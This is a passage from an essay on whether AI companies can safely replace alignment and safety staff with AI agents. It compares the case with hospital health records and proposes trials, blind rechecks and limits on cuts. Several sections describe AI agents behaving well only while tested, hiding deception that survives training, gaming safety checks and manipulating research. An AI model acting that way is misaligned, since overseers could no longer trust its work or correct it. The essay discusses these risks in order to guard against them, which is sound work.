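A hospital could use much the same EHR for years, but an AI company may replace its best model several times a year. AI can also take over the main part of a researcher's job, and some of the checking, which the EHRs of 2005 could not do for clinicians. A disappointing trial of AI in January is therefore weak evidence about what it will be able to do by December.

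AI companies also have stronger reasons than EHR vendors to fix their tools. Many EHR vendors designed their products for billing departments rather than clinicians, whereas AI researchers use the systems they build. Carlsmith points out that difficulties in judging research done by AI also slow capabilities research and other sciences, so companies have commercial reasons to solve them. He cautions that mistakes may matter less in those fields and that the solutions could arrive too late for alignment.

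Fast AI progress is a reason to expect large savings, but it also makes waiting for them cheap. If AI will be able to do the work of 20 safety staff in six months, keeping them until then costs about $3 million at $150 an hour. A hospital that had to wait ten years for its savings would have had a much stronger reason to cut staff early.

### Whether safety reports could become like billing

Much of the burden on clinicians came from billing rules, but alignment researchers don't have to justify each experiment to an insurer. The closest equivalents in alignment research are system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks; safety cases, which give a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use; and reports to regulators.

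The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary code to help companies comply with the European Union's AI law, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It gives a company two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. The company then has to update the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. Staff have to investigate the cause and keep the records for at least five years.

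Anthropic has found that a safety requirement can displace better safety work. Its policy used to require a comprehensive assessment every three months, which Anthropic says "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing". It once finished its evaluations three days late because the teams were improving them. Anthropic later extended the interval to six months.

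Even so, paperwork probably takes a far smaller share of staff time than in medicine. If a risk report takes ten people a month, or 1,600 hours, and a company with 200 safety staff publishes four a year, the reports take 6,400 of the staff's 400,000 annual working hours, or 1.6%. Clerical work in the EHR took about 23% of the Wisconsin family physicians' day. Anthropic could also change how often it publishes risk reports, whereas a hospital cannot change an insurer's rules.

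Safety reports are also more useful to the people who write them than billing codes are to doctors. OpenAI documents why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and when that reasoning might stop holding, which someone has to think about anyway. OpenAI also wrote a single framework to meet Californian and European requirements, which avoids some duplication.

This could change if governments demanded different forms, or if every new use of an agent needed its own safety case. AI could draft the documents, but a person would have to check them against the evidence. Anthropic's policy recommends very high standards of evidence once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, because the AI could have manipulated that research.

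### Problems that nobody feels

Doctors noticed the extra typing because they had to do it. Nobody feels a missed alignment failure in the same way, and a reviewer who overlooks faults may have less work than one who finds them. Staff complaints are therefore a much less reliable warning in alignment research. EHRs also caused some errors that clinicians could miss, such as wrong drug orders, but a pharmacist or a patient's reaction could reveal them.

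Another difference from the health-record case is that training agents to do well on a safety check may make them better at passing it without making them safer, so a company has to keep renewing its checks. An EHR form doesn't change when a hospital measures how long its doctors spend on it.

Correcting flawed research late could be expensive. Bodkin and colleagues warn that flaws in AI-produced research can carry over into a trained model, and that these flaws may be impossible to detect and would require retraining to remove. If the company has already used that model to help build its successor, it may have to re-examine both.

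### Published conditions for handing work to AI

Josh Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025) proposes two conditions for replacing people with AI agents. The agents must be more capable than the people they replace in every respect that matters for the task. They must also be more trustworthy, which requires them to be about as safe as they appear.

Clymer compares the agents with human employees, who also make mistakes and leak secrets. He suggests testing the agents' capability by having them work alongside staff for several months. A company could also leave a year of alignment research out of a model's training data and see whether the model makes the same discoveries. He expects trustworthiness to be harder to establish, since agents might behave well only while people are testing them.

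A company might hand over the work to AI agents without deciding to. In Clymer's example, agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks a day, the equivalent of 5,000 people working eight hours each. Even if a researcher still has to click "approve", they cannot usefully oversee all that work.

In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, asked how people who cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to give them good ones. Clymer proposed proceeding in small steps, with each trusted system checking a successor that does slightly longer tasks. People would mainly have to ensure that the early systems were not faking. Another commenter replied that this was the central difficulty, because training away the signs of deception may leave the deception in place.

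A partial remedy from the same discussion is to use some tests only to accept or reject a model, never to train it. A flawed model can still pass by luck or after many attempts, but it has had less opportunity to learn the test. This helps with the narrower question of staffing, where a company can also choose tasks whose results people can judge. Yudkowsky's objection is much harder to answer for tasks such as deciding whether a model is scheming.

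Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* allows for handing over one task at a time, with people filling in where the AI is weak, such as in strategic decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly recommends that, for AI agents in general, developers relax approval requirements only as agents demonstrate reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

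Bodkin and colleagues add the condition that staff understand the research they are responsible for. In their comprehension audits, independent auditors pick a piece of research and question the responsible staff, who have to explain it without AI help. The staff must understand the design and process thoroughly, but do not have to explain a model's inner workings better than the rest of the field can. If they fail, work that depends on the research stops until they fix the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its permission to release models.

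A company could meet these conditions for trusting AI with work and still need everyone it employs. To justify cutting jobs, it also has to show that handing the work to AI frees staff time.

### Staffing promises in safety frameworks

No frontier lab appears to have promised in its safety framework to keep a minimum number of safety staff. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources". The company also promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, but those employees do not have to work on safety.

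The EU code comes closer to a staffing rule. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, it requires companies to give the people who manage risks access to information and enough staff, money and computing power. A company could still halve its safety team and argue that the remaining half was enough.

A company could easily meet a fixed headcount by giving people new job titles. A better promise would be to publish how many hours safety staff spend on each release, and to make no cuts without a measured gain. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, which gave it an opportunity to add a promise like this.

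### A procedure for reducing staff

A company could turn these conditions into a procedure for one kind of work at a time, such as sorting reports of misuse:

1. Have people and AI do the same work separately for about three months. Decide beforehand what error rate and saving would justify a smaller team.

2. Count everyone's hours, including those of product engineers, senior researchers and outside testers who answer questions or repair mistakes. Use logs where possible, rather than people's own estimates.

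3. Have experts recheck a random sample without knowing whether a person or an AI did the work, or what the first reviewer decided. Keep these cases out of the AI's training.

4. Reduce the team by no more than the measured net gain, then measure again before any further cut and whenever the model changes.

5. Keep enough practised people to take the work back.

The blind recheck is necessary because, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, a record of accepted and rejected results looks the same whether or not the reviewer read them carefully. The sample also has to be large. If experts recheck 300 results and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. A team that handles 10,000 cases a year could still have up to about 100 serious errors.

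The last step limits how far a company should cut. In the earlier example, a team of 20 could spare four people because AI saved a net 160 hours a week. If the company makes that cut and later has to withdraw the AI, the remaining 16 people have 640 hours a week. They need 320 for the work AI never did, which leaves 320 for the 480 hours of work it had taken over, enough to do two thirds of it. If the company had cut 12 people, the remaining eight would need all their hours for the work AI never did and could do none of the work it had taken over.

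The people who stay also need practice working without AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI weakens the skills overseers need. If each of the 16 spent two hours a week on this practice, it would take 32 hours, and the team could spare three people rather than four.

For four people, a three-month trial delays savings of about $300,000. It also takes experts' time, and the team may find the double work tedious. The larger drawback is that the procedure works only for tasks a team does often enough to measure. No company decides 300 times a year whether a new model is scheming, so the procedure could not justify cutting the people who make that judgement. The company might employ more of them than it needs, but it would have no good way to find out.

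### Whether a company in a race can wait

A company that fears losing to a less careful competitor may object that it has no time for trials. Anthropic similarly argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing if its safeguards were not ready. The current version commits it to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead.

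Redwood Research thinks that if a developer is in a great hurry and cannot get more time, handing over almost everything to AI is probably the best option. It also says that a rushed handover "poses huge risks" and that having more time would be much better.

Both arguments concern how quickly a company should develop AI or rely on it, and neither is a reason to dismiss people. A company in a race can give agents as much alignment research as it likes on the first day and keep its staff while it measures the results. Keeping 200 safety staff for three months costs about $15 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. A small organisation that has to choose between salaries and computing power has a better case for cutting staff, though it could run the trial on a sample of the work.

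Checking may also delay a release, which could help competitors. But dismissing the people who check makes the delay longer unless the company also checks less. An executive who wants to check less should argue that the risk is acceptable, since the savings on staff are too small to affect the race.

Competing AI companies have sometimes accepted much larger delays. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards. A month later, OpenAI shelved a flagship model.

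A race also makes an early cut harder to undo. An AI company that took two years to replace the safety staff it had cut would release several generations of models in the meantime.
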